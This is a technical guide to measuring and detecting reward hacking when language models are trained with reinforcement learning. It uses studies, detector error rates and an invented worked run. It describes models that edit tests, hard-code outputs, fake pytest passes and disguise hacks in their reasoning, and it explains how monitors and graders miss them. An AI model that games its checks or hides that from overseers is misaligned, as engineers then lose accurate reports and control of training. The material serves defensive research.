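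The grader gap can also contain honest mistakes. Khalifa and colleagues give two examples from the same trained model, Qwen3-8B. On one problem, the model wrote a general program that mishandled overlapping time intervals, and it passed because none of the visible tests had any. On another, the model wrote a program that returned 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9, the inputs in the two visible tests. Both programs pass the visible tests and fail on other inputs, but only the second is reward hacking.

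Engineers should therefore also measure the gap between the training grader and the independent grader on the base model. Zhang's untrained models already made the kinds of mistakes that the weak tests accepted. A gap that grows during training is stronger evidence of hacking, but someone still has to read some of the responses the two graders disagree about.

### Countdown-Code

Countdown-Code, a number-puzzle environment, gives the cleanest measurements of a growing gap between training reward and true reward, because Khalifa and colleagues can compute the true reward exactly even if the policy edits the test.

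They first applied GRPO directly to eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles. Two in eight is a rough rate, since the onset of hacking can vary a lot between runs of the same recipe.

The team then took the models that hadn't hacked and fine-tuned them on worked solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the check. As developers commonly do, the team kept every example that passed the test, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of them, or fewer than 200, were hacks.

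After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Once reinforcement learning began, hacking rose sharply within about 100 steps in the most susceptible models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the hacking rate peaked at between 80% and 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Token selection explains some of the gap between training and evaluation, at least for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hacked in 96.3% of responses when it always picked the most likely next token and in 85.0% when it sampled with the usual randomness. The rate stayed near zero in Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

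The proportion of hacks among the 2,000 fine-tuning examples also mattered. Of the three proportions tested (5%, 10% and 20%), hacking started latest at 5% in all three small models. In Llama-3.2-3B, hacking ended at about 80% whatever the proportion. This fits the growth equation, in which a higher starting share makes hacking take off earlier but doesn't change its final level. In the two Qwen models, however, the 5% runs also levelled off at a lower rate.

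The true reward stopped improving when hacking began. It levelled off in the two models that hacked without fine-tuning and fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, so the latter two were no longer producing some of the correct solutions they had been able to find. To an engineer watching only the proxy reward, the models would have appeared to keep improving.

#### What independent grading made possible

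Khalifa and colleagues also used the true reward to remove hacked examples from the fine-tuning data, then repeated the reinforcement learning unchanged. Hacking stayed near zero for the whole run, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. They needed an exact grader only once, before training started.

Another remedy reduced the reward for detected hacks by 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. This kept hacking below 20% while the true reward continued to rise. A hack that earns 0.25 still earns more than an honest failure, which earns 0, so under the growth equation some hacking should persist on puzzles that the policy can't solve.

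Instructions not to touch the test file reduced hacking even faster, but with the stricter version the model also stopped solving puzzles, and the true reward fell to zero. Counting only hacks would have made this look like the best result, so the count needs to be paired with a measure of real success.

The models also hacked on HumanEval, a set of Python problems outside the training data. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that an LLM judge labelled as hacks rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models mostly hard-coded the answers to the visible tests, which was not the method they had practised in training. A benchmark with weak tests can therefore overstate how much skill transfers, because hacking may transfer too.

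### Grading the same code twice

In Countdown-Code the true reward is exact because the task is simple arithmetic. Realistic programming tasks need a second evaluator that blocks known tricks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* describes an evaluator of this kind alongside the one that gives the training reward. The study examines how hacking spreads between cooperating agents, but the agents were first trained separately.

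The leaky evaluator ran submissions with pytest, a standard program for running Python tests. A submission could pass dishonestly in three known ways. It could end pytest early with a success code, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. The strict evaluator called the submitted function on the same inputs, in a separate process without pytest, and compared the results as text.

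The team counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if its code contained one of the three tricks, it passed the leaky evaluator, and it failed the strict one. Code that contains a trick may never run it, or may solve the problem anyway. A submission that fails only the strict evaluator may have failed for an unrelated reason.

The team trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 GRPO steps on 1,461 difficult programming problems, with another 163 held out. When the system prompt described the tricks, the leaky pass rate rose in all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, so almost all the apparent progress was hacking. Prompts that forbade the tricks delayed and reduced hacking but didn't stop it.

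In the other setting, the models had read documents about the testing software earlier in their training, and the prompt said nothing about hacking. The leaky pass rate again rose above the strict one for all four models, and the three known tricks accounted for most of the difference. The Qwen models sometimes passed the strict evaluator, but mainly by hard-coding the answers to test cases. The strict evaluator couldn't detect this because it used the same test inputs, so its pass rate was also too high and the gap between the two evaluators understated the hacking.

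Reading the models' reasoning could not replace the second evaluator. In this setting, an LLM judge found that the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the Qwen models' confirmed hacks and nearly all of those by Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

### Renaming the objects

A stricter grader can be easy to build when the engineer can alter the task's structure. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east. The model must find the rule, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car.

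The loose verifier checks only whether the answer classifies the listed trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The strict verifier renames every train and car, keeps their colours and other properties the same, and tests the same answer again, so a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails.

In one experiment, two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model were trained, one against a loose verifier and one against a strict verifier, and both copies were scored with both. In the run with the loose verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The strict score then levelled off while the loose one kept rising, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. Engineers hope to see reward keep rising, so the training reward alone gave little reason for concern. In the run with the strict verifier,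 the difference stayed near zero.

Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table gives results for the hardest level. The last column adds the strict passes and the shortcuts to estimate the result under the loose verifier.

| Model | Passes the strict verifier | Passes only the loose verifier | Total the loose verifier would accept |
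| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 of 250 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 of 250 | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 of 250 | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 of 250 | 1% |

The loose verifier would have put the smallest GPT-5 model first, although it solved almost none of the puzzles.

Helff and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Their training experiment is good evidence that a loose verifier can cause the shortcuts. The comparison between released models is weaker evidence, because the team had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Also, two Olmo-3 models trained with RLVR used no shortcuts, and Olmo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, used them on only 13 of the 1,000 puzzles.

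### Validating with the training reward

A mistake in the evaluation code can remove the benefit of a strict grader. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In some runs the verifier checked only the format of the response, not the answer.

At first, the validation code reused the training reward, so the measured "accuracy" of the two runs with the format-only verifier was near 100% at each of 80 steps. When Hou graded the final models on the test problems with an exact verifier, those runs scored 26.0% and 22.5%. A run trained with the exact verifier scored 44.4%, and the untrained model scored 18.3%.

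With the example problems that Hou put in the prompt, the untrained model already formatted 94% of its responses correctly, and training on the format-only reward raised this to 97%. The reward curve would have looked as if it had hit a ceiling early. The model's responses were ordinary attempts at the problems and didn't look like deliberate cheating, but its reward didn't depend on whether they were right.

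Hou's measurements also show why both graders should score the same rollouts. Before training, the model scored 42.3% on held-out problems when it always picked the most likely token and 21.4% when it sampled with the usual randomness. Training rollouts are sampled, so comparing them with a validation score from the first method would have shown a gap of about 21 points even with the same model and grader.

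### Why the training log can't settle the question

Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor can't, in general, replace a second, independent grader, however much of the training run it records. Even a log of every prompt, response, verdict and weight update could be the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or a quarter of them are wrong.

If both runs start from the same model and make the same random choices, the policy writes the same first response in each, the verifier returns the same verdict, and the training program makes the same update. The same is then true of every later response. Whether a response is really correct does not affect any of these steps, so the two logs are identical.

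A monitor that reads only the log can't distinguish the two cases, so if it raises an alarm in 90% of runs of the second kind, it also raises a false alarm in 90% of the matching runs of the first kind. Moya and colleagues prove that even an engineer who knows some accepted responses are wrong can't be certain from the log which ones they are. They also prove that the log isn't enough to choose a change to training that is certain to reduce hacks without also reducing correct responses.

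These results apply to reward curves and histograms because both come from the log, but other monitors may still work. A person who knows what the task requires can read a program that overwrites its own tests and see that it hasn't solved the problem. Moya and colleagues say that such knowledge can rule out the misleading alternative. A curve can also inform someone who knows how curves looked in earlier runs with known outcomes. In each case the information about correctness comes from outside the verifier.

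Their experiments show that a bad run can look good for a while even when graded strictly. In a small simulated problem where 30% of accepted responses were hacks at the start, correctness improved and then declined, while reward rose throughout. With 10% hacks at the start, both improved throughout the observed period, and with 50%, correctness fell from the beginning. A good result early in training therefore doesn't show that correctness will keep improving.

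#### Audits of some of the responses

Moya and colleagues also tested whether a run could be corrected with audits, each of which checks whether one accepted response is really correct. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those digits but wrong earlier, so copying the hint was a hack. At first, the model produced a mixture of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers.

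After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The team then added a correction that makes audited hacks less likely. It leaves out any part of the change that would affect how fast the pass rate grows, so in theory the probability taken from hacks goes to correct responses. With the correction, 97.2% of responses were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter of them were.

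A quarter of the audits was probably enough because every hack was of the same kind, so reducing hacking on one prompt reduced it on others. The audits would help less if each hack were specific to one problem. The proof also assumes that the audits cover all the hacks and that the verifier never rejects a correct response, though this experiment shows that full coverage isn't always necessary.

### Where strict graders go wrong

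A stricter grader can reject good work. The audit confirmed errors in only about half of the programs that passed Zhang's original tests and failed the stricter ones. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, inputs that the problem statement didn't allow, disagreements over conventions, and time limits.

Zhang's estimate also fell as the audit became more careful, from 68.84% under the first set of written rules to 59.91% and then 47.57%. In an early manual check of 24 rejected programs, 8 verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests. If 80% of a model's responses are correct and a strict grader wrongly rejects 5% of those, the grader gap is four percentage points even with no hacking.

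Graders for mathematics can also be wrong. According to *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, rule-based verifiers miss correct answers in unfamiliar formats, while verifiers that are themselves language models can be reward-hacked. If one of each served as the two graders, either could be wrong when they disagreed, and an engineer would have to read the disputed answers to find out which.

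A strict grader can also share the training verifier's weaknesses, as the coding agents' strict evaluator did with hard-coded answers, so a grader gap of zero shows that the two graders agree but doesn't rule out reward hacking.

### Finding hacks with a limited number of audits

Strict grading by people or expensive models costs the most, so engineers usually audit a sample. If a share f of the accepted responses are hacks, a random sample of n contains none of them with probability (1 − f)^n. Finding at least one with 95% probability takes 59 audits if 5% are hacks and 299 if 1% are. Estimating f precisely takes more audits than finding one hack. If 10 of 100 audited responses are hacks, the 95% confidence interval for f is about 5% to 18%.

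The timing of audits matters as much as their sample size. An exploit that spreads as fast as some of those Prime Intellect planted could go from rare to dominant between two audits 100 steps apart. Saving the rollouts at least lets the engineer find when the exploit began.

Engineers can identify before training which problems are most likely to reward incorrect solutions. Zhang had the base model write 16 solutions to each problem and ran both the weaker and the stricter tests on them. On the 77 training problems where some solutions passed only the weaker tests, 45.9% of the rollouts that earned reward during training later failed the stricter ones. On the other 173 problems, the figure was 2.1%. This method finds mistakes that the base model already makes, but 16 samples would rarely contain an exploit that appears once in a thousand attempts.

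*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) covers some of that blind spot by testing the verifier directly. It proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means running it on large numbers of generated responses to find wrong ones that it accepts, before a policy can find them.

Audits aimed at suspicious problems can't be used directly to estimate how common hacking is overall, because they pick out the worst cases. The usual fix is to give every accepted response a known probability of being audited and to weight each result by the inverse of that probability. An audited response that had a 25% chance of being chosen then counts four times. Moya and colleagues warn that very small probabilities give very large weights, so a few audits can dominate the estimate.

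### When the independent grader becomes the target

Training on a better grader does no harm if the grader is exact, though it takes more resources. Khalifa and colleagues could have removed the reason to hack by training on the true reward of their puzzles, but in most realistic tasks an exact check of every rollout is impractical or impossible. They recommend less demanding methods where possible, such as filtering the data once or comparing files before and after a rollout to detect edits to the tests.

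Training on a flawed grader rewards the policy for finding the flaws. Helff and colleagues closed the gap between their verifiers by training on the strict one, which removed the shortcut of listing names. Their result can't rule out a shortcut that still works after renaming, because both verifiers would accept it. Tan's Dafny checker was strict about proofs, but the policy still earned reward by exploiting weak specifications.

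A strict grader also becomes less reliable when engineers use its scores to make decisions about a run. Stopping runs, choosing checkpoints or adjusting the recipe according to those scores selects for responses that the grader rates highly, though far more weakly than training on them does. A small set of human audits that never influences any decision about the run avoids this problem. Engineers can compare the audit results with the strict grader's from time to time, and a growing difference would mean that the grader needs replacing.

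## How much should an odd curve raise suspicion of hacking?

An engineer has to decide whether an odd curve justifies the work of independent grading. That depends on how often reward hacking produces the shape, how often clean runs produce it, and how common hacking is among similar runs.

### From a shape to a probability

Bayes' rule combines these three rates. The likelihood ratio is the share of hacked runs that show the shape divided by the share of clean runs that show it, and

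odds of hacking after seeing the shape = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose 10% of a team's runs end up hacking, and reward jumps in 60% of hacked runs and 10% of clean runs. A jump is then six times as likely in a hacked run as in a clean one, so seeing one raises the odds of hacking from 1:9 to 6:9, or from a probability of 10% to 40%. In 100 runs, 6 hacked runs and 9 clean runs would jump, so most jumps would still come from clean runs.

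Now suppose a large gap between the training verifier and a strict grader is 20 times as likely in hacked runs. If a run that jumped also shows such a gap, the odds of hacking become 120 to 9, a probability of about 93%. Multiplying by 20 is valid only if that ratio also holds among runs that jumped. Two signs with the same cause can't both count in full. For example, a jump in held-out reward adds almost nothing to a jump in training reward if the same verifier scores both.

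A smooth curve is only weak evidence against hacking, because some hacks grow without a jump. With these figures, its likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, which lowers the probability of hacking from 10% to 4.7%.

How often a curve shape appears in clean runs limits how much it can raise suspicion of hacking. If 10% of clean runs jump, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 10 even if every hacked run jumps, so a jump can raise a 10% prior probability of hacking to at most 53%. If 30% of clean runs jump, it can raise that prior to at most 27%.

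### Which of these rates has anyone measured?

No published study appears to have counted how often reward jumps, saturates early or splits into two clusters in both hacked and clean runs, so the 60% and the 10% are guesses. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the proxy reward alone can't reveal hacking because it improves whether or not the model is hacking, which would put the ratio near 1. That is probably right for a steady rise. A jump may have a higher ratio, but only records of earlier runs with known outcomes could show that.

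*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning* provides the closest measurement for hacked runs, using biases planted in the judge. In five of the six runs that hacked, use of the planted feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. With so few runs, this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to over 99%. The measurement also tracks use of the feature rather than total reward, and the feature earned a large bonus.

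Measuring the likelihood ratio well would take many runs. If 6 of 10 hacked runs and 1 of 10 clean runs jumped, the estimated ratio would be 6, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 41. With 100 runs of each kind and the same rates, the interval would be 3.3 to 11, and a jump would raise a 10% prior probability of hacking to between 27% and 55%.

The prior probability of hacking is easier to study, but it varies greatly between experiments. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes seven GRPO runs in which a small model played Wordle for a flawed proxy reward. The model was not hacking at the end of any run. In the run with the strongest incentive, it began to collect proxy reward by playing longer games, but it had stopped by the final checkpoint.

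| Experiment | Runs | Runs that hacked | Probability of hacking after a jump, if the ratio is 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted judge biases | 8 | 6 | 95% |
| Countdown-Code, without fine-tuning on hacks | 8 | 2 | 67% |
| Wordle | 7 | 0 | at most about 76% |

The last figure uses a prior of 35%, the highest that seven runs without hacking allow at 95% confidence. In all three experiments, the researchers knew that the reward had a flaw. An ordinary run may not have one, so its prior should be lower. A prior of 10% would fit a team whose verifiers have a usable loophole in 30% of runs and whose policies exploit it in a third of those runs.

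The ratio of 20 for a strict grader is also a guess, but it has better support. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, the gap between acceptance and correctness was 39 percentage points before GRPO and grew to 97 points. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five seeds. In Zhang's runs, where hacking didn't spread, the gap stayed constant.

Strict graders sometimes raise false alarms. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, uses hidden tests as one of its detectors. Its researchers reviewed by hand every problem that any detector flagged, and found that the hidden tests had failed some honest solutions and passed some hacks. The review covered only flagged problems, so the tests may have missed more hacks. These errors also concern single solutions, whereas a ratio for whole runs depends on how the gap changes during training.

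#### Detectors with published error rates

Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for automated detectors on 15,247 training episodes. The episodes come from Atari games, simulated robots and similar environments, not language models. Precision depends on how common hacking is in the test set, so 78.4% implies a likelihood ratio of 3.6 if half of the episodes involved hacking, and 33 if a tenth did.

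EleutherAI tried to predict which exploits a language model would later use in more than 10% of its responses. It gave the model the opening words of exploit-minded reasoning, measured how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that opening on its own. The trend over the earliest checkpoints ranked 16 cases, 6 of which became exploits, with an AUC of 0.90, and a slightly later cutoff ranked them perfectly (AUC 1.00). But the model learned the exploits through supervised fine-tuning, and most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data. EleutherAI worries that the task was too easy.

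The Wordle project is the most direct test of whether training logs can be used to distinguish hacking from harmless change. Its author used six diagnostics computed from logged games to compare hacked policies with a harmless policy that had moved about as far from the original. None was specific to hacking. The test used one seed and a model with half a billion parameters.

Adding the reward to other evidence has not clearly helped either. In the experiments with planted judge biases, the monitor that read the policy's reasoning still missed three of the six hacked runs when it was also given each response's reward, and it estimated the onset of hacking less accurately in the runs it caught. *RH-Detect* (2026) compares six language models as detectors of reward hacking across several datasets, but uses transcripts rather than the shapes of curves.

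Any measured ratio could also change once engineers use the curve's shape as a stopping signal or a penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this risk for training-time diagnostics in general.

### A rule of thumb turned into code

The open-source monitor rlwatch has alarms for two of these shapes. By default, it ignores the first 50 steps, measures the variance of the rewards over the next 20, and uses that as a fixed baseline. It gives a warning when the variance exceeds three times the baseline and a critical alert when it exceeds six times. According to *Detectors*, rlwatch's overview of its alarms, a critical alert means the engineer should probably stop the run.

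If the engineer also supplies individual rewards, the tool collects up to 200 of them and applies Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a sample departs from having a single peak. A p-value below 0.05 triggers a warning.

With 0/1 rewards and a pass rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). Honest progress from 5% to 50% therefore raises it from 0.0475 to 0.25, or 5.3 times. The highest possible variance is 0.25, so whether an alarm can go off at all depends on the pass rate during the baseline:

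| Pass rate during the baseline | Warning when the pass rate reaches | Critical alert when it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 2% | 6.3% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | never |
| 10% to 90% | never | never |

A policy that improves from 1% to 7% on hard problems without hacking would trigger an alert to stop the run, while one that starts at 35% could hack on every problem without triggering a warning. The documentation recommends a higher multiplier for sparse 0/1 rewards, which would prevent some false alarms. But no multiplier can separate hacking from learning with these rewards, because two runs with the same pass rate have the same variance.

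The dip test gives too many warnings when rewards are 0 or 1. A mix of zeros and ones always has two peaks, and with 200 rewards the test would give a warning whenever at least a tenth are passes and at least a tenth are failures. Nearly every 0/1 run meets that condition at some point, so the warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* describes a third alarm, meant to detect slow hacking. It goes off when the mean reward moves in the same direction for 50 consecutive steps and changes by more than 0.1 in total. With 512 rollouts per step, chance alone typically moves the mean by about two percentage points, so even if the model improved steadily by half a point per step without hacking, the measured mean would reverse direction many times. A jump that lasts 20 steps is too short to set off the alarm.

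The variance rule makes more sense for graded scores with a stable spread, such as those of a reward model after subtracting the base model's mean for each prompt. Suppose ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1, and an exploit used in a fraction f of rollouts adds g points. The variance is then

1 + f(1 − f)g².

With g = 10, the variance reaches the warning level of three times the baseline when about 2% of rollouts use the exploit, which is early enough to be useful. With g = 3, it is at or above that level only while between one third and two thirds of rollouts use the exploit, a period of about six steps at the growth rate fitted to Prime Intellect's word "midnight". With g below about 2.8, it never reaches that level. Whatever the value of g, the variance returns to normal once all the rollouts use the exploit.

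An exploit can also reduce the variance of rewards from the start. *Learning to Present* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to make slides by calling tools. The policy ended up calling only one tool, which reported success whatever the state of the slides, and the variance fell. The high variance at step 300 came from habits left over from the base model, though the researchers had first read it as healthy diversity.

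Practitioners also disagree about what high variance means. Von Csefalvay attributes it to unstable optimisation and suggests a lower learning rate, whereas rlwatch's documentation says the learning rate is rarely the answer. Neither source gives error rates for its advice. The announcement of rlwatch's first release includes demonstrations on a synthetic run and a small GPT-2 run, but both show a collapse in the policy's randomness, so they don't test the reward alarms.

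### One invented run, five checks

Suppose a policy trains on 1,000 coding problems with a 0/1 reward from unit tests, using 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem at each step. Reward stays near 0.35 until step 100 and reaches 0.80 by step 120. The engineer has confirmed that no setting changed and that the earlier rollouts don't pass when graded in other answer formats.

The variance rule would miss this jump because the variance, p(1 − p), falls from 0.23 to 0.16. With the invented rates above, the probability of hacking is now 40%.

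Each pass through the problems takes about 31 steps, so if the order is fixed, no problem comes up twice during a 20-step jump. The policy must therefore have learned something that carried over between problems, such as a general skill, an exploit that works on many problems, or a habit that lets it use answers it had memorised.

The checks below go roughly from least to most effort, assuming no stricter tests exist yet. If stricter tests do exist, regrading the saved rollouts with them should come first.

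If honest ability hasn't changed and an exploit explains the whole rise, between 56% and 87% of the accepted rollouts at step 120 must be hacks. The chance that ten randomly chosen ones include no hacks is then below 0.03%. Reading ten and finding only clearly honest solutions would therefore nearly rule out the possibility that an exploit the reader can recognise explains the whole rise. Finding programs that overwrite the tests would be nearly conclusive evidence of hacking.

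The engineer should compare rollouts from before, during and after the jump. In the work on planted judge biases, one trial agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and dated the onset to step 631 instead of step 116. Reading the code is also better than reading the reasoning. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, 35 of the 56 exploits found at an early checkpoint had no exploit-related words in their reasoning and looked accidental.

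People can judge such texts fairly consistently when they know what to look for. Five of the researchers who planted the judge biases labelled 120 responses as showing no, weak or strong use of a given shortcut, and pairs of them agreed on 85% of the labels on average. Judging is harder for an engineer who doesn't know what the exploit is.

In the invented run, most programs accepted after the jump wrap their code in a handler that catches every error and prints nothing. This could be ordinary defensive coding, so reading the programs doesn't settle whether the model is hacking.

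Repeating the run with another seed up to step 150 takes 76,800 rollouts. If the jump returns, the recipe tends to produce it, but the cause could still be either a loophole or a learnable skill. If it doesn't return, the engineer learns little, because onset varies between repeated runs, as in *SimHack*.

For example, if 70% of hacking jumps and 80% of genuine ones recurred by step 150 of a rerun, a rerun with no jump by then would have a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 in favor of hacking. In the invented run, the jump recurs at step 130, which hardly changes the probability of hacking.

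Estimating the pass@k ceiling by sampling the base model 256 times on each problem takes 256,000 rollouts, the same number used in 500 training steps. If a strictly graded ceiling were 0.60, at least 0.20 of the reward would come from problems that the base model never solved. The policy has visited each problem only about four times by step 120, so this result would be strong evidence of an exploit, though a new general skill could also explain it. A ceiling above 0.80 would show very little. The engineer in this example has only the training verifier, which may also accept the base model's hacks, so the measured ceiling of 0.97 is uninformative.

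Memorised answers can't explain the jump, because the base model rarely completes the truncated training problems word for word, and the policy passes 79% of 100 newly written problems under the same type of checker. If the policy had passed only 40% of the new problems, memorisation would have been the leading explanation, although hard-coded outputs for particular problems would produce the same low pass rate.

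Ruling out a harmless cause raises the probability of the remaining causes, including hacking. Suppose the 60% chance of a clean run consisted of 15% for memorised answers and 45% for a general skill. Ruling out memorisation would then raise the probability of hacking from 40% to 40/85, or 47%.

The engineer writes many more tests for 100 of the problems, regrades the saved rollouts from steps 100 and 120 with this stricter test suite, and measures how much the stricter score rises for each point of training reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a ratio for models that answer questions about charts. Accuracy rose by 0.17 per unit of reward when the reward checked only the format, and by 0.72 to 0.77 when it checked the answer. Those values come from a different task, so they are only a rough guide.

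In the invented run, the strict pass rate rises only from 0.33 to 0.36, a ratio of 0.03/0.45 = 0.07. If such a gap is 20 times as likely with hacking as without it, the probability of hacking goes from 47% to about 95%. A rise to 0.50 would have suggested a mixture of learning and hacking. With a rise to 0.66, the ratio would have been 0.33/0.45 = 0.73, and most of the jump would have been real.

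The engineer then reads the programs on which the graders disagree, since the new tests could be at fault. The main code in these programs contains a mistake that always triggers the handler, so they print nothing. The training checker compares the expected and actual outputs line by line and stops at the end of the shorter one, so it accepts an empty output on every problem. The engineer no longer needs a likelihood ratio to judge whether the reward was hacked.
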